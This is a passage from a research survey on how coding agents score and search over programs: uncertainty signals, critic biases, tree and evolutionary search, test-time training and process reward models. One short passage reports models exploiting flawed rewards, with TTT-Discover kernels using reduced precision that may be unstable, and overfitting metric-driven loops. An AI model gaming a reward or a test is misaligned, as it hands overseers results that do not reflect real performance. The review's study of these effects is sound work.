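A written critique requires a model call, so some researchers have looked for signs of incorrect code that take less computation to obtain. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty on small models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. On HumanEval, the models' stated confidence was only weakly correlated with correctness (no stronger than 0.33). The best measure, the share of several sampled programs that passed the tests, reached 0.84 for one model, but it is a form of execution feedback.

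For their correction experiments, Rakasi and colleagues used a small classifier that estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activity. In one version, the agent regenerated its program whenever the estimate exceeded a threshold. In the other, it regenerated until a program passed the tests. Both allowed up to five attempts.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Retry when uncertain | Retry until tests pass |
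|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 39% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 81% | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | HumanEval | 61% | 58% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | BigCodeBench | 27% | 24% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench | 30% | 26% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | BigCodeBench | 18% | 24% | 38% |

Retrying when uncertain lowered Pass@1 in five of the six cases. Rakasi and colleagues explain that the classifier could not identify which programs needed replacing, so the agent often replaced a correct first answer with a wrong random sample. The one improvement came from the model with the lowest starting accuracy, which had the fewest correct programs to lose.

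The HumanEval results cover only 31 problems, so a 3-point drop is a single problem. The advantage of retrying until the tests pass is also hard to interpret, because the same tests appear to have stopped the loop and graded the final program. If so, the agent had an oracle, and its score is close to Pass@5 by construction. The experiment is better evidence that weak uncertainty signals can do harm than of how much tests help.

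A model's internal activity may still contain more information about correctness than its stated confidence. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) use the task of summing the odd elements in even positions as an example. CodeLlama 7B assigned a higher probability to a wrong program that used the odd positions than to a correct one. Its stated confidence did not favour the correct program either.

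The method feeds the model pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task and records its hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It subtracts one program's hidden state from the other's and finds the main direction in which the differences vary. A new program's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Choosing among sampled programs by this score improved Pass@1 on HumanEval by an average of 21.3% relative to a single program, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, an existing ranking model. On BigCodeBench the improvement was 51.1%, but choosing at random gave 32.5%, so the score accounts for only part of the gain.

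This approach requires labelled pairs of programs and access to the model's internals, so developers cannot use it on models they can reach only through an online service. It suggests that asking a model for a grade is an inefficient way to extract what it has computed about its own code.

Critics could be most useful for requirements that tests do not cover, such as a ban on a particular library. Tang compared models' self-assessments on such requirements with automatic checks of the code and found that the models consistently overestimated their compliance. They could state a requirement correctly in a plan and then violate it in the program. For a library ban, a simple script that searches the code for forbidden imports is more reliable than a critic.

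### Bias towards a model's own code

A model that grades its own work might also prefer it for reasons other than quality. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tests this by having models choose between two solutions to the same MBPP problem without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. But Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's solution in the same pairs, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time, so self-preference could account for only the remaining 11 or 12 points.

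Much of that remainder came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude Haiku chose it 84% of the time. On normalised versions of the code, no model significantly favoured its own. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing. Outside code, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports a similar lack of strong bias when four models revised answers that a program could check.

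These results are compatible with the poor self-verification that Lu and colleagues found. A model can show no preference for its own code over another model's and still overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. In ORPS, where all the candidates come from one model, overlooked mistakes matter more than a general preference for the model's own code, which would raise all the scores about equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

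Style can still affect how the critic ranks candidates. A wrong program with a clear docstring may outscore a correct one without one. Removing comments and docstrings before the critic reads the code should reduce this effect, but it could also remove explanations that would help the critic understand the program.

Irrelevant wording in the prompt can also sway a critic. *Bias in the Loop* tested models as judges of code generation, code repair and test generation, and added cues about, for example, a program's position, its length, or an authority's opinion of it. The models were often accurate without these cues. Adding a cue raised accuracy when it favoured the right answer and sharply lowered it when it favoured the wrong one, particularly on hard cases.

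One type of cue suggested that a program had been refined, and agents that revise their code may give this cue unintentionally. After the first round of ORPS, each candidate builds on an earlier attempt, and the critic also reads the reasoning given in its favour. An audit should therefore include later rounds as well as first attempts, and repeat some judgements with reworded prompts.

When a model compares two programs side by side, their order can also affect its judgment. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), models predicted which code developers would prefer. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy after accounting for position was 8–24% for general-purpose models and 10–45% for models fine-tuned as judges. An agent that ranks its candidates by knockout should make each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls. *On the Effectiveness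 of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) avoids the problem by having models judge each solution on its own.

### What the ORPS experiments establish about its critic

Yu and colleagues' ablation, which removed execution or reasoning from the system, is the most direct evidence on which parts of ORPS matter. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 162 LBPP problems and reported running time relative to the benchmark's reference solutions.

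| Version | Pass@1 | Problems solved | Average tests passed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ORPS | 59.9% | 97 | 75.7% | 84% |
| Without execution | 43.8% | 71 | 56.4% | 201% |
| Without reasoning | 55.6% | 90 | 74.5% | 125% |

Without execution, the agent solved 26 fewer problems and took more than twice as long. Without the reasoning before each new program, it solved only seven fewer, a difference small enough that random variation between runs could explain much of it. Reasoning had a larger effect on speed.

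No version removes only the critic's score, so its separate contribution is unmeasured. A related experiment suggests that the model's scores are weak without execution results. When the same model scored individual lines of its reasoning instead of whole attempts with their results, Pass@1 was 38.3%, compared with 40.1% for plain chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no search. The experiment changed both what the model scored and what information it had, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

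A direct test would compare ORPS as published with a version that shuffles the critic's scores among the candidates in each round. The critiques would still guide the next attempts, but the scores would carry no information. If Pass@1 on hidden tests stayed the same, the scores would be adding nothing. A third version could drop the critic and use its calls to generate more programs. Developers who have kept logs can use less compute by grouping candidates with similar outcome rewards and checking whether those with higher critique scores pass hidden tests more often.

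Yu and colleagues print one critique in full, and it can be checked by hand. It concerns the LBPP problem of splitting a list into groups that share a divisor. Both the earlier and final versions of the program compare each number only with the last member of a group, so they return 1 for [2, 6, 9] instead of 2. The critique misses this flaw.

The critic's advice to sort the list made the program worse on some inputs. Given [9, 2, 6], the earlier version puts 9 and 6 in one group and 2 in another, and correctly returns 2. The final version sorts the list first and returns 1. The program can also return too many groups. On [2, 3, 6, 9, 10] it builds [2, 6, 9], [3] and [10], although two groups, [2, 6, 10] and [3, 9], are enough.

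The final program also lacks the promised gain in efficiency. The critic recommended sorting the list and then making a single pass, which would take time proportional to n log n, but the final program still compares each number with the last member of every group until it finds a match. For 1,000 different primes, both versions make 499,500 comparisons, and the final one also has to sort the list. Yu and colleagues describe the revision as correct and say that the process improved performance, but they don't give a test result for the final program. They fault the chain-of-thought program for its nested loops but don't mention that it also returns 1 on [2, 6, 9].

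A correct program has to choose the fewest primes such that each number in the list is divisible by at least one. This is a form of the set-cover problem, which has no known algorithm that is fast on every input, so a sort and a single pass were unlikely to be enough.

One example cannot establish how often the critic makes such mistakes, and Yu and colleagues may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to the critic's accuracy. A slow program that tries every set of primes would have exposed the error on short random lists, and an agent could write and run one with about as much work as another critique.

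## Using the reward to decide what to try next

Once an agent has scored a program, it can submit the program, revise it, go back to an earlier one or start over. A score that helps with one of these decisions may be useless for another. For instance, an agent can use a strict correctness gate to choose which program to accept, but not which failed program to repair.

### Six search strategies

| Strategy | How the agent chooses its next step | What the score must get right | When effort goes to waste |
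|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Draws another program from scratch | The ranking of finished programs | The model repeats a mistake, because no attempt uses feedback from another |
| Refining one chain | Revises the latest program until it passes | The decision to accept | The original approach cannot work, so repairs only treat symptoms |
| Keeping the best so far | Revises the best program and undoes any change that does not raise the score | The comparison between old and new | Progress needs two changes together, and neither helps alone |
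| Beam search | Extends the K highest-scoring attempts | Which attempts will lead to good programs | The K attempts are near-copies of each other |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Balances high-scoring attempts against ones it has rarely tried | The promise of each attempt, averaged over noisy results | The budget is too small to return to any attempt often |
| Evolutionary search | Picks programs from a large population for the model to modify or combine | A ranking fine enough to register small improvements | Most programs get the same score, or each evaluation is slow |

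Future promise is the hardest of these things to measure. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programs, one that does nothing and one that contains all the necessary logic but has a small syntax error. Both score zero, though only the second is worth repairing.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) estimates promise by trying each option and keeping count. Wei and colleagues report that systems for code usually treat each complete program as a node in a tree, with its revisions as branches. The agent selects a node, has the model revise it, runs the result, and adds the reward to the record of every program it descends from. One version of the selection rule picks the node with the highest

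U = V̄ + C × √(ln(N_parent + 1) / (N + 1))

V̄ is the node's average reward, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and C sets the weight on exploration. Suppose C is 1.4 and the search has visited the parent seven times. Program A averages 0.8 over six visits, so its U is 1.56. Program B scored 0.5 on its only visit, so its U is 1.93, and the agent tries B next.

Averages can mislead when the agent will submit only one program. If the revisions on one branch score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and those on another all score 0.5, the second branch has the higher average, but the best program is on the first. Wei and colleagues list the maximum as the usual choice for code. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, likewise rate an earlier program by the best result the model has obtained from it.

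The benefit of reusing earlier programs in a search depends on the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, write 25,600 versions of a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. When the model wrote each version independently, the best took 5,352 microseconds to run. When it started from earlier versions instead, the best took 2,061 microseconds.

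The result was different on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where the program has to find a function that proves the lowest possible upper bound on a constant. Independent attempts reached 0.380906. OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, did worse with the same model and number of attempts, reaching 0.380965, although its long prompts left many responses unfinished. A fast kernel probably comes from many small savings, whereas a single attempt at Erdős' problem can contain a complete numerical method.

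### MaxCode

A search for fast code needs only one fast program, so slow attempts do no harm. Ou and colleagues therefore maximize the best reward in a chain of revisions, whereas standard reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of the rewards. Three revisions with speedups of 1.5 add up to 4.5, while two failures followed by a speedup of 3 add up to 3, yet the chain with the failures contains the faster program.

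With this goal, the value of a state s is

V(s, u) = E[max(u, G)]

where u is the best reward so far and G is the best reward still to come. The right next step can depend on u. Suppose a cautious revision is sure to give a speedup of 1.8, and a bold one has a 20% chance of 3 and otherwise fails. If the best so far is 1, the cautious revision is better, with an expected best of 1.8 against 1.4. If the best so far is 2, the cautious revision adds nothing, while the bold one raises the expected best to 2.2.

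The state contains the task with its original code, the latest program, the execution feedback and a critique that diagnoses bugs and bottlenecks and suggests changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote both the programs and the critiques, with extended reasoning switched on for the critiques. In its untrained form, MaxCode adds the critique, the best result so far and, in some versions, the full history to the prompt for the model to use. It never calculates the expectation in the formula.

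Ou and colleagues added these parts to two existing searches. The stronger one, CUDA-LLM, generates eight candidates in each round, runs them and continues from the fastest correct one. If none is correct, it repairs all eight in parallel until at least one is. The experiments used 68 C++ problems from PIE and 200 problems from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU kernels that replace standard PyTorch code. Half of the KernelBench problems came from level 1, which covers single operations, and half from level 2, which covers combinations of them. The table shows each method's median best speedup across problems.

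| Method | KernelBench level 1 | KernelBench level 2 | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 independent programs | 1.00x | 1.02x | 1.32x |
| CUDA-LLM | 2.49x | 1.45x | 1.42x |
| CUDA-LLM with MaxCode | 3.17x | 1.61x | 1.74x |

Independent attempts hardly beat the standard code on KernelBench, so most of the speedup came from building on earlier programs. MaxCode's medians were 27.3%, 11.0% and 22.5% higher than CUDA-LLM's. Both searches wrote the same number of programs, but MaxCode made extra model calls for its critiques, which may explain part of the gap.

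The other search, Effi-Learner, revises each program only once. Adding MaxCode left the median at 1.00x on KernelBench and raised it from 1.00x to 1.03x on PIE.

Ou and colleagues also tried every combination of the additions to the prompt. Including the full history with critiques gave the highest median on level 1 and PIE. Including that history and repeating the best result gave the highest median on level 2. Single additions helped less and occasionally did slight harm. A critique therefore seems most useful when the prompt also includes a record of what the model has already tried.

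The trained part of MaxCode, which none of these results involve, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that predicts from the first steps of a search the best speedup it will eventually reach. Ou and colleagues call this prediction the reward-to-go. Because speedups vary widely between problems, the model predicts one of five bins instead of an exact number. A program that is wrong or no faster than the original falls in bin 0. On level 1, the other bins start above speedups of 1, 1.4, 3.2 and 4.75. The agent can then write more candidates than it has time to run, and run only those with the best predictions.

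The trained model gave mixed results. On a random subset of problems, it lowered the median speedup from 3.24x to 2.44x on level 1 and from 1.72x to 1.62x on PIE, and raised it from 1.22x to 1.24x on level 2. It improved the average ranking on level 2 and PIE. Ou and colleagues suggest that eventual speedups are hard to predict, and that the training data did not match how the model was used. The data came from plain chains of revisions, while CUDA-LLM always continues from its fastest candidate. The 20.3% improvement in the paper's abstract equals the average of the three gains from the untrained version.

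### Storing failure diagnoses in a tree

*ReMCTS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds written diagnoses to a tree search so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes it made on other branches. A numerical reward can rank failed programs but doesn't describe what went wrong. After each rejected program, the model records the type of error, the symptom, the root cause, a hint for repair and a severity rating. The prompt for each revision includes the latest diagnoses from that branch. A shared memory also collects diagnoses from every branch, and the agent retrieves the two that best match the current program and its feedback. The agent empties this memory before the next task.

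The diagnoses also affect which program the agent selects. ReMCTS adds up to 0.4 to U when a branch's failures are mild, the reward is rising and the diagnoses contain hints. It subtracts up to 0.6 when the failures resemble severe ones already in memory. In the earlier example, program B scored 1.93 and program A scored 1.56. If B's failures had a similarity of 0.9 to a severe one, the penalty would be 0.54. With no bonus, B would drop to 1.39 and the agent would return to A.

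When visible tests are available, ReMCTS bases 60% of the reward on the share of tests the program passes, 20% on whether it compiles and runs, and 20% on a review by the model. It accepts only programs that pass every visible test. Without visible tests, it relies on checks of the function's interface, static analysis, four simple assertions written by the model, and the model's review.

Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on HumanEval and a cleaned-up version of MBPP. Each search ran for up to eight iterations and generated five new programs per iteration. The visible tests were the examples in the HumanEval prompts and the first assertion of each MBPP task, and hidden tests graded the final program. The table shows the number of problems solved, summed across the five models. The counts for ReMCTS without visible tests are calculated from the percentages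 in the paper.

| Method | HumanEval (of 820) | MBPP (of 2,135) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 645 | 1,405 | 2,050 (69.4%) |
| ReMCTS without visible tests | 688 | 1,374 | 2,062 (69.8%) |
| ReMCTS with visible tests | 745 | 1,547 | 2,292 (77.6%) |

With visible tests, ReMCTS solved 364 problems that the single attempt missed and failed 122 that the single attempt solved. Without them, it gained 43 problems on HumanEval and lost 31 on MBPP, so nearly all the overall improvement depended on having tests.

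A larger budget did not make up for missing tests. On MBPP without visible tests, Qwen3-32B solved 71.9% of problems with one attempt, 70.5% with ReMCTS, 69.1% with up to 16 rounds of Reflexion-style repair, and 64.2% with best-of-32. As in the experiments on retrying when uncertain, extra attempts can lower accuracy when the signal is weak. Without visible tests, making ReMCTS wait until its third iteration before accepting a program raised accuracy by an average of 1.55 points.

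The tree was also not always better than a single chain. With visible tests, Reflexion-style repair beat ReMCTS on MBPP for all three models in that comparison. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scores were 94.2% and 81.0%. ReMCTS did better on HumanEval. Wang and colleagues conclude that one chain can be enough for short tasks where the visible assertion is informative, and that a tree is more useful when feedback is incomplete or noisy.

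The stored diagnoses improve accuracy modestly. Removing the shared memory lowered accuracy by 0.97 points on average across 12 settings, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, for Qwen3-8B on MBPP with visible tests. Removing the branch's own history made almost no difference on average. The trees had an average maximum depth of only 1.2 to 1.6 levels, so most branches had little history to store. A similar tree search with neither kind of memory scored 5.07 points lower than ReMCTS across six settings with visible tests, so each kind may partly make up for the loss of the other.

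### Searches driven by one measured number

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, as a tool for open scientific problems and for improving computing infrastructure. The user supplies a problem description, a simple initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. Language models propose changes to programs from a database, and the system compiles and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the database.

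Selecting purely by score could fill the database with variants of one program. AlphaEvolve can prevent this by splitting the population into islands that evolve separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length or complexity and compares each program only with others in its group. A long program can then survive even if a short one scores higher, and may later contribute an idea to a better program.

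For mathematics, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve mainly to evolve programs that search for an answer within a fixed time limit, instead of programs that construct one directly. One compute-heavy model call can then produce a search method that examines many candidates with little compute. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that using the agent inside Google led to a 20% cut in the extra data that the Spanner database writes to storage. In two days, the agent also found better rules for managing a cache, a job that had previously taken people months.

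Designing the evaluator can take far more human work than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The design of the search also affects results. With matched budgets, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports better results than two other open-source evolutionary systems on six of nine problems. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which the agent runs the search itself, without a fixed evolutionary procedure, and a separate verifier scores the results. The system periodically clears the agent's context, which lowers the cost and helps the agent find new ideas.

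In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies a much simpler search to the training of a small language model. According to Data Science Dojo, a coding agent reads a file of instructions and a 630-line training script, edits the script and trains a model for five minutes. If the validation score improves, the agent commits the change to the version history, and otherwise it undoes the change. The agent also reads the peak memory use, but it doesn't use this to decide whether to keep the change.

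That score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text held back from training. It does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can change the architecture and still compare results fairly, as Garry's List points out. The five-minute limit allows about 100 experiments overnight. Fortune (2026) reports that Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, obtained a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments.

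A loop that keeps every improvement also keeps some lucky results. Suppose 100 changes have no real effect and the scores differ only through independent random noise. The expected number of times a new score beats all the earlier ones, including the original program's, is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The agent would therefore commit about four useless changes. It could catch many of them by retraining both the old and new versions with different random seeds before committing. Reusing the same validation data causes a related problem. *CVEvolve* (2026) warns that a metric-driven search can overfit the development data unless a holdout test guards against it. As with hidden tests, the agent must not see the holdout results during the search.

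### Updating the weights during the task

A system can go further and train the model on the problem it is trying to solve. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' TTT-Discover does this for one problem at a time. At each of 50 steps, gpt-oss-120b writes 512 programs, 64 from each of eight starting points, and the system then updates a small set of added weights. A run costs about $500. *MARTI-MARS²* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains several models beforehand, on many problems, to work together in a tree search.

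Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but this task needs one excellent program. TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. An update based on the average makes the best attempt more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the middle one alone. With β = 2, the update also makes the middle attempt less likely, about two-thirds as strongly as the worst one. This calculation leaves out a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

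On the GPU kernel, training with this objective, with β adjusted for each starting point, lowered the best runtime from 2,061 to 1,203 microseconds. Training on the average reward lowered it only to 1,986, and the best human entry took 1,371. Search still mattered, because when each attempt started afresh, training with the new objective reached only 5,274 microseconds, hardly better than independent attempts with fixed weights. These comparisons cover one kernel and report only the best program from each run, so the exact differences may be partly due to luck.

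TTT-Discover also improved the bound for Erdős' problem from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. In two past AtCoder programming contests, its programs would have taken first place on the official private tests, which the system did not use for training. On a second kernel task, its programs were not significantly faster than the best human entry.

The method currently works only with continuous rewards such as runtime. Pass/fail tests often give every attempt from a starting point the same reward, so the update can't favour one attempt over another. That rules out many ordinary coding tasks unless the developer can find a graded score, such as the share of tests passed.

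Training also makes a flawed reward more harmful, because the model can learn to exploit it. Competition organisers who reviewed the TTT-Discover kernels noted that the kernels store some values at reduced precision. The rules allowed this, but it could make larger workloads numerically unstable. TTRL, an earlier method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe, trains on a whole set of test problems. It has no independent evaluator and treats the majority answer as correct, so it risks reinforcing a wrong consensus.

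Keeping written notes may work as well as updating the model's weights, with less computation. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weight updates in TTT-Discover and a similar system, ThetaEvolve, with two sets of notes, one of practical lessons about writing valid programs and one of ideas that have raised scores. The model writes and updates the notes itself, then adapts the ideas to each program it is about to revise.

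The notes gave better results than weight updates on all five mathematical problems in the study. On the three problems where Liu and colleagues measured computation, the notes required 82.8–84.6% less. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on two of the problems. Higher is better for the autocorrelation inequality, and lower is better for Erdős' problem.

| Method | Second autocorrelation inequality | Erdős' problem |
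|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 0.944771 | 0.380957 |
| Search with weight updates | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Search with notes | 0.949248 | 0.380927 |
| Search with both | 0.944141 | 0.380944 |

Combining notes with weight updates gave worse results than either one alone, possibly because the updated model also had to write the notes, but had been rewarded only for good programs. The differences in results between notes and weight updates are small. Liu and colleagues also took the weight-update results from the original papers instead of rerunning them, and did not test GPU kernels, where training had helped most. The study supports the claim that weight updates are an inefficient way to use feedback on these problems more strongly than the claim that notes are better in general.

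The reward can also train a model that designs the search, while the model that writes the programs stays fixed. *HarnessTTT* (2026) compares a trained designer with a fixed one on two mathematical problems, over 15 rounds of 32 proposed search procedures each. On a scale where a designer trained with the paper's preferred rule scores 1.00, the fixed designer scored 0.14 on packing circles into a square and 0.21 on finding a matrix with a large determinant. A designer trained with GRPO, a common alternative rule, scored 0.38 and 0.26.

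## Deciding between execution rewards and a trained reward model

A developer can score attempts with a trained outcome or process reward model instead of running programs and asking a model to criticise them. Both kinds of reward model need labelled examples in advance. Some process models can score a program before it is finished.

| | Trained outcome reward model | Trained process reward model | Execution with self-critique |
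|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed in advance | Programs labelled correct or wrong, usually by running tests | Labels for lines, functions or steps of a plan | None |
| Needed for each new task | Only the task description | Only the task description, or also test results in some designs | Tests, either supplied or model-written |
| What it can score | A finished program | A line, a function or a step of a plan | A finished program, or in ORPS a round that includes one |
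| Cost per attempt | One pass through the scoring model | Usually one pass for each step | Test runs and a written critique |
| Typical failure | Ranks programs with small bugs too high | Learns from noisy labels, or judges a plan without knowing how the code behaves | Follows a wrong test or a mistaken critique |

### Outcome models learn from past test results

A trained outcome model reduces the number of tests run at inference time, but its training labels usually come from running tests. For *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests. They kept the programs it wrote during training, which ranged from poor to good. Programs that passed every test became positive examples, and those that failed any became negative examples. The researchers also paired problems with programs written for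 other problems, to teach the outcome model to reject irrelevant code.

The finished scorer selects programs about as accurately as methods that write and run unit tests, and takes a tenth as long. Earlier scorers were weaker. When choosing among eight programs on LiveCodeBench, the general-purpose reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 37.7%, compared with 43.6% for CURE, a test-based method. *Scoring Verifiers* (2025) also reports that tests written by the best language models beat trained reward models on most measures.

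A scorer that only reads code can miss errors that a single run would reveal. Zhu and colleagues warn that it may even give a high score to plausible code with broken syntax. When they use the scorer for training, they therefore parse each program first and set the reward to

R = ln(1 + e^r) if the program parses, and 0 otherwise

where r is the scorer's raw output. The logarithm is always positive, so code that does not parse always ranks last.

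In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy an agent loses when it replaces tests with a scorer. They trained scorers on CodeContests and on mathematical problems solved with code, then had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 128 programs per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when each method chooses among 64 of those programs. The last row is an oracle result because it uses the full test suite both to choose programs and to grade them.

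| Selection method | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs per second on CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common program | 2.6 | 84.2 | 66.4 | 64,778 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter scorer | 6.3 | 81.4 | 69.7 | 23 |
| Ten tests, then most common program | 17.1 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 121 |
| Ten tests, then scorer | 18.1 | 90.1 | 86.6 | 66 |
| All tests | 20.7 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 3 |

Most of the improvement came from filtering with ten tests. Adding the scorer raised results by one point on CodeContests and half a point on MBPP, but lowered them by more than two points on HumanEval. The scorer had no training on HumanEval problems, and using it alone there gave worse results than choosing the most common program. Filtering with tests also made scoring faster on CodeContests, because it removed most programs beforehand.

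The scorer's mistakes explain why the tests helped so much. On average, it ranked programs that failed a syntax check 97th out of 128, so most were already near the bottom, but it ranked programs that failed the tests 65th, close to the middle. Orlanski and colleagues found that the scorer overrated programs with small bugs that left the overall structure intact. An agent that has even a few reliable tests should run them first. A scorer alone is more useful when every run requires slow preparation, such as starting a container.

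When several programs pass the visible tests, a trained reward model can help choose among them. Wang and colleagues use one in MARTI-MARS², the system that trains several models to search together. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a program would pass the hidden tests. After a search that generates 60 programs, the agent submits the highest-scoring program that passed the visible tests. Without the reward model, it submits the last program that passed them.

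Adding only the scorer changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.2 percentage points across five combinations of models, an average gain of about 0.6. For a further 11–13% of problems, the search had written a correct program but the agent submitted a wrong one. On a separate benchmark, the scorer ranked a correct program above a wrong one about 79% of the time, up from 73% before fine-tuning. It may do worse in use, where every wrong program it scores has already passed the visible tests. Like MaxCode's trained predictor of future speedups, it can be informative without improving the search much.

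The training method also mattered. Wang and colleagues trained the scorer to predict each program's result directly. When they trained it on pairs of programs instead, its ranking accuracy fell to 67%, lower than before training. Training on pairs worked well for Zhu and colleagues, however.

### What counts as a step in a program

Researchers have tried several definitions of a step in code, because a line may mean little until the rest of the program exists, whereas an intermediate step in mathematics often contains a result that a reader can check.

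The smallest unit that reward models commonly score is a line of code. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) labelled lines without human annotators. A larger model rewrote each line of a correct program, either changing what the line did or preserving its function. They then ran the modified program and labelled the rewritten line positive if every test passed and negative otherwise. MBPP's tests accepted some faulty lines, so they added more tests before labelling. The resulting process model classified 84% of good lines correctly but also accepted about 35% of bad ones.

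Ye and colleagues used this process model to train CodeT5+, a small code model with 770 million parameters. They compared the process model with several outcome rewards, including one from an outcome model trained on the same labelled data. The table shows results on 100 MBPP problems with extended tests.

| Reward during training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
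| Outcome model trained on the same data | 20.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 |
| PPOCoder, an outcome method using test results | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| Process model | 18.7 | 43.0 | 63.8 |

The process model gave the best results when the trained model had many attempts, but the outcome model gave the best Pass@1. Ye and colleagues claim in their abstract that process supervision has an advantage on complex tasks, but the outcome model also had the higher Pass@1 on the problems with the longest reference solutions, at 6.6% against 5.7%. On HumanEval the process model led slightly, with a Pass@1 of 13.6% against 13.2%. These results support using line-level rewards to make a model's attempts more varied, which helps an agent only if it can then identify the correct one.

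Line-level rewards have a clearer role in training than in selection. Dai, Wu and colleagues point out in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* that a program that fails every test gives a model nothing to learn from. Their process model scores each line as it is generated, and they report the most benefit on long tasks. An agent with fixed weights has less need for line-level rewards because it can read the error messages and revise the program.

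Functions are a larger and more meaningful unit. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, prompt the model to write programs as a main function followed by short helper functions, each with a description. Their process model scores the program after each function, and the agent averages the scores. To label an unfinished program, a model completes it K times, and the label is the share of completions that pass the tests. If half of all possible completions would pass and K is 8, the standard error of the label is

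√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18

so labels of 0.3 and 0.7 could easily describe equally good beginnings. Larger values of K reduce the noise but take more computation.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise in the process model's training labels using finished programs, whose labels are much more reliable because they come directly from tests. They update the process model on the noisy labels, check how well it predicts the finished programs' test results, and then adjust the noisy labels to improve those predictions.

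On 131 LiveCodeBench problems, a single attempt by OpenAI's o4-mini solved 77.1%. Choosing among eight of its programs raised this to 79.4% with an outcome model and 80.9% with the function-level process model. Selecting with the process model solved two more problems than selecting with the outcome model, which is weak evidence that scoring each function was worth the extra labels.

### Giving a process model the test results

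Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, score each step of a written plan. They found that a process reward model trained on plans alone, as is usual for mathematics, was no better than random scores for choosing among programs. An abstract step such as "store the values in a dictionary" can lead to good or bad code, so they also gave the model the code and its test results.

The training data came from a tree search that generated plans for 600 problems from the APPS benchmark and wrote programs from them. Each step's label was the average share of hidden tests passed by the programs that followed from it. If a step led to three programs that passed 90%, 95% and 100% of the tests, its label was 0.95. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict these labels from the problem, the plan, the code and the execution feedback.

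At inference time, the agent does not revise programs that pass the visible tests. If a program fails, CodePRM scores each step of its plan, and the generator rewrites any step with a score of 0.5 or less before writing new code. The agent can use these step scores to locate a fault, which it could not do with a single score for the whole program.

When used only to choose among 16 programs from GPT-4o-mini, CodePRM solved 54% of introductory APPS problems, 52% of interview problems and 23% of competition problems. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter process model, which does not use test results, solved 38%, 35% and 17%. CodePRM's full search also beat RethinkMCTS by an average of 4.2 percentage points across two generators and six sets of 100 problems. RethinkMCTS is an earlier tree search that rewrites plans from execution feedback but has no trained scorer.

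Li and colleagues also compared CodePRM with models that weren't trained specifically as scorers. GPT-4o-mini and the original Qwen model both scored better when the prompt included code and test results, but CodePRM was better at choosing among finished programs. This is direct evidence that training a scorer can add to the benefit of execution feedback.

The advantage was less consistent within the full search. The table shows the percentage of hidden tests passed with each scorer under two rules for deciding which steps to rewrite.

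| Scorer | Steps rewritten | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
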